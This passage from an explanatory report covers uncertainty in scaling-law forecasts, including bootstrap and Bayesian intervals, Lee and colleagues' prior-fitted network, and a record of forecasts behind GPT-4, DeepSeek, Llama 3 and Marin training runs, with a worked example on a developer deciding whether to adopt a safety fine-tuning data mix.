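A mistake does less harm if the developer can reverse it. Suppose the developer keeps the old model ready, measures the new mix's effect in live use, and switches back if the effect is bad. If this takes a quarter of the model's planned time in service, any worsening lasts only a quarter as long. Adopting the mix is then worth about 2.1 when k is 3 and 1.8 when k is 6, so the developer should adopt it either way. Knowing the effect perfectly beforehand would add only 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, so the developer has much less reason to pay for more research first.

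When k is 6, adopting is worthwhile as long as the developer can reverse a bad result before about 90% of the service period has passed. This ignores any loss from switching back. If switching back loses the equivalent of 2 points, the 25% chance of having to do so lowers the value of adopting by about 0.5 points.

The developer also has to notice the harm. If the models answer about 16% of harmful requests, measuring the difference between their rates with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 2,700 harmful requests per model. And some changes can't be undone. A company can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them, and withdrawing a model doesn't take back dangerous instructions it has already given.

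### Estimating the uncertainty of an extrapolation

So far we have assumed a standard error of 3. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate it. For a curve fitted to 30 runs, a program draws 30 runs at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the curve to this sample, records the forecast, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the forecasts estimates the standard error, and the middle 950 forecasts form a 95% interval.

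This interval covers only the chance variation in the runs, because every refit uses the same equation. If that equation is wrong, the interval can miss the true value by a wide margin, as it does in the earlier example of a sum of two power laws. That example has measurements at only three sizes, so a program would add small random errors to them instead of resampling them. If each measurement is accurate to about 2%, the 95% interval for the single power law's forecast at size 10,000 is roughly 1,390 to 1,650, while the true value is about 7,300.

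Bayesian methods can allow for more than one shape of curve. They start from a prior, which gives every possible curve a probability before the data come in, and then raise the probability of curves that pass close to the measurements. The result usually has no exact formula, so a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of constants for the curves, choosing more probable sets more often. The spread of their forecasts gives the interval.

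Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced this sampling with a neural network. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, some with sudden changes of slope and some that fall, rise and fall again. They trained the network to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its beginning. The trained network produces the forecast and interval for a new curve in a single pass.

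On 72 curves from image classification, the network's typical error was about 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best fitted equation. On machine translation, it did worse than one of the MCMC methods, with an error of 2.5% against 1.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that preparing the network for complicated curves made it less accurate on the translation curves because they were so simple.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were right. If a method's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. They averaged the squared gap over many confidence levels. For their network, this average ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 across four groups of curves, equivalent to a typical gap of 23 to 34 points. The MCMC version of the best simple equation had typical gaps of 20 to 44 points. These figures don't show whether the intervals were too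 narrow or too wide, but they are a good reason not to take a stated 90% literally.

The network's prior also excludes any new break after the last measurement if the curve is still falling at that point. Lee and colleagues excluded such breaks because almost anything could happen after one, so allowing for them would make the forecasts too vague to be useful. In one of their examples, the error fell at first and later rose, and the network did not predict the rise when given only the first fall.

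The same method can help choose which model to train next. Starting from four measurements, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added the point where the network's prediction was least certain, and the network's forecasts improved more than those of the MCMC methods. A developer with a decision to make would do better to train the model whose result is most likely to change that decision, since the result at a very uncertain point may not affect it.

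### When the standard error leaves out the curve's own faults

König and colleagues point out that only a larger run can show whether a result carries over to full size. Even a carefully calculated standard error from small runs therefore leaves out the risk that the result won't carry over.

Suppose the developer looks back at similar forecasts and finds an extra source of error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If it is independent of the first error, the two combine as

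total standard error = √(3² + 4²) = 5

The predicted improvement is still 2 points, but the chance that the new mix helps falls from 75% to 66%. When k is 3, the value of adopting the new mix falls from +1.1 to −0.3, so the developer should keep the old one. The value of perfect knowledge rises from 1.4 to 3.2, which makes a larger test run much more attractive.

If the developer can undo the change after a quarter of the service period, the extra uncertainty raises the value of adopting it from 2.1 to 2.3, because the developer keeps the benefit of a surprisingly good result and can cut short a bad one. When k is 6, the value falls from 1.8 to 1.4 but remains positive.

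The curve may also fail completely. Suppose there is a small chance that the new mix will make harmful answers 5 points more common, and that otherwise the original forecast and its standard error are right. If k is 3 and the change is permanent, a 7% chance of this failure is enough to make adopting the new mix a mistake.

The Marin team looked for such failures by testing settings it did not plan to use. In one design, training looked fine at the intended learning rate, and the largest spike in one gradient was about 6 times its median. A 20% increase in the learning rate for that part of the model raised the ratio to about 60, and a 40% increase raised it to about 700. Dial's team changed the design. A curve fitted only to runs at the intended learning rate would not have shown that the design was so close to failing.

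### Forecasts made before the large run

A record of past forecasts is the best source for the extra error term. For several years, developers have used forecasts to plan large training runs. Willison (2023) quotes the AI researcher Sam Bowman as saying that forecasts let teams propose training projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that they will succeed. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

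| Model | Forecast | Result | Decision it informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Final loss, from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute | Close to the forecast | Committing to an expensive run |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (2024) | Performance, from models with a thousandth of the compute | Close to the forecast | Learning rate, batch size, and the split between model size and data |
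| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | Best size of 402 billion parameters, with 16.55 trillion tokens | Meta trained no rival model at full size to test this | Model size |
| Delphi 25B (Marin, 2026) | Final loss, from runs with 300 times less compute | Within 0.2% | Whether the recipe scales predictably |
| Marin 129B (2026) | Loss of 2.252 | Lower, by less than 1% | Design of the 535B model |
| Snowball 67B (Marin, 2026) | Loss target | Within 1% | Design of the 535B model |
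| Marin 535B (2026) | Score on the Paloma benchmark, from runs 300 times smaller | On track in September | Whether the launch design was ready |

Developers published the forecasts for the first three models only with the results, so they could have left out any that failed. Marin publishes its forecasts before or during the run, which makes failures visible. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model. The model did better than predicted, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

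An error of 1% is small for a forecast of the final loss but large compared with the effect of many changes to the training recipe. At a loss of 2.25, a 1% error is about 0.023. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the first worked example, doubling the training tokens cut the loss by 0.017 or 0.029, depending on which constants we use. A forecast of the difference between two recipes can be more accurate if the same error affects both and cancels out, but we can't tell from the record of final losses whether it does.

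The record still influenced what Marin did next. Dial explains that the two earlier runs were evidence that the architecture trained stably. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design for the 535-billion-parameter model, so such a design needed a larger advantage to justify the risk. The team also wanted a model that came close to the best available ones, and such a model loses value only gradually as its quality drops. Dial contrasts this with a model meant to be users' first choice, which has little value unless it matches the best. A team building that kind of model might reasonably take a risk that Marin avoided.

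The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model will be harder to judge. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs the Marin team, called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team changed the data mix before the run finished on 5 November. If the model beats the forecast, the cause may be those changes, an error in the forecast or both.

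Developers also use fits to choose training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted an equation that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions of 200 groups of text, sorted by topic and quality. The team used the equation to help choose the mixture for its latest large run. But measuring how much better that mixture was than another would take a second large run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) similarly describes a scaling-based framework for pretraining decisions.

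A few accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a developer's intervals are reliable. If the developer's 90% intervals really contain the truth only 60% of the time, there is still a 22% chance that the first three will all contain it, though the chance for the first ten is under 1%. Marin's headline forecasts are single values, so they can't be used to check how often an interval contains the truth.

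The forecasts in the table covered loss, general performance or the best model size, and the benchmark forecasts listed in Marin's *About Delphi* were for exam-style questions, code and maths. None concerned safety behaviour, so the developer with the new safety-data mix can't base the extra error of 4 points on this record.

That developer could build a record with fairly little compute, because fine-tuning takes far less than pretraining. Before each safety fine-tuning run, they would write down the expected change in harmful answers and a standard error, and afterward they would compare the forecast with the result. With twenty such comparisons, they could estimate the typical size of the forecast error to within about 16%, provided the runs resemble the one they are planning.
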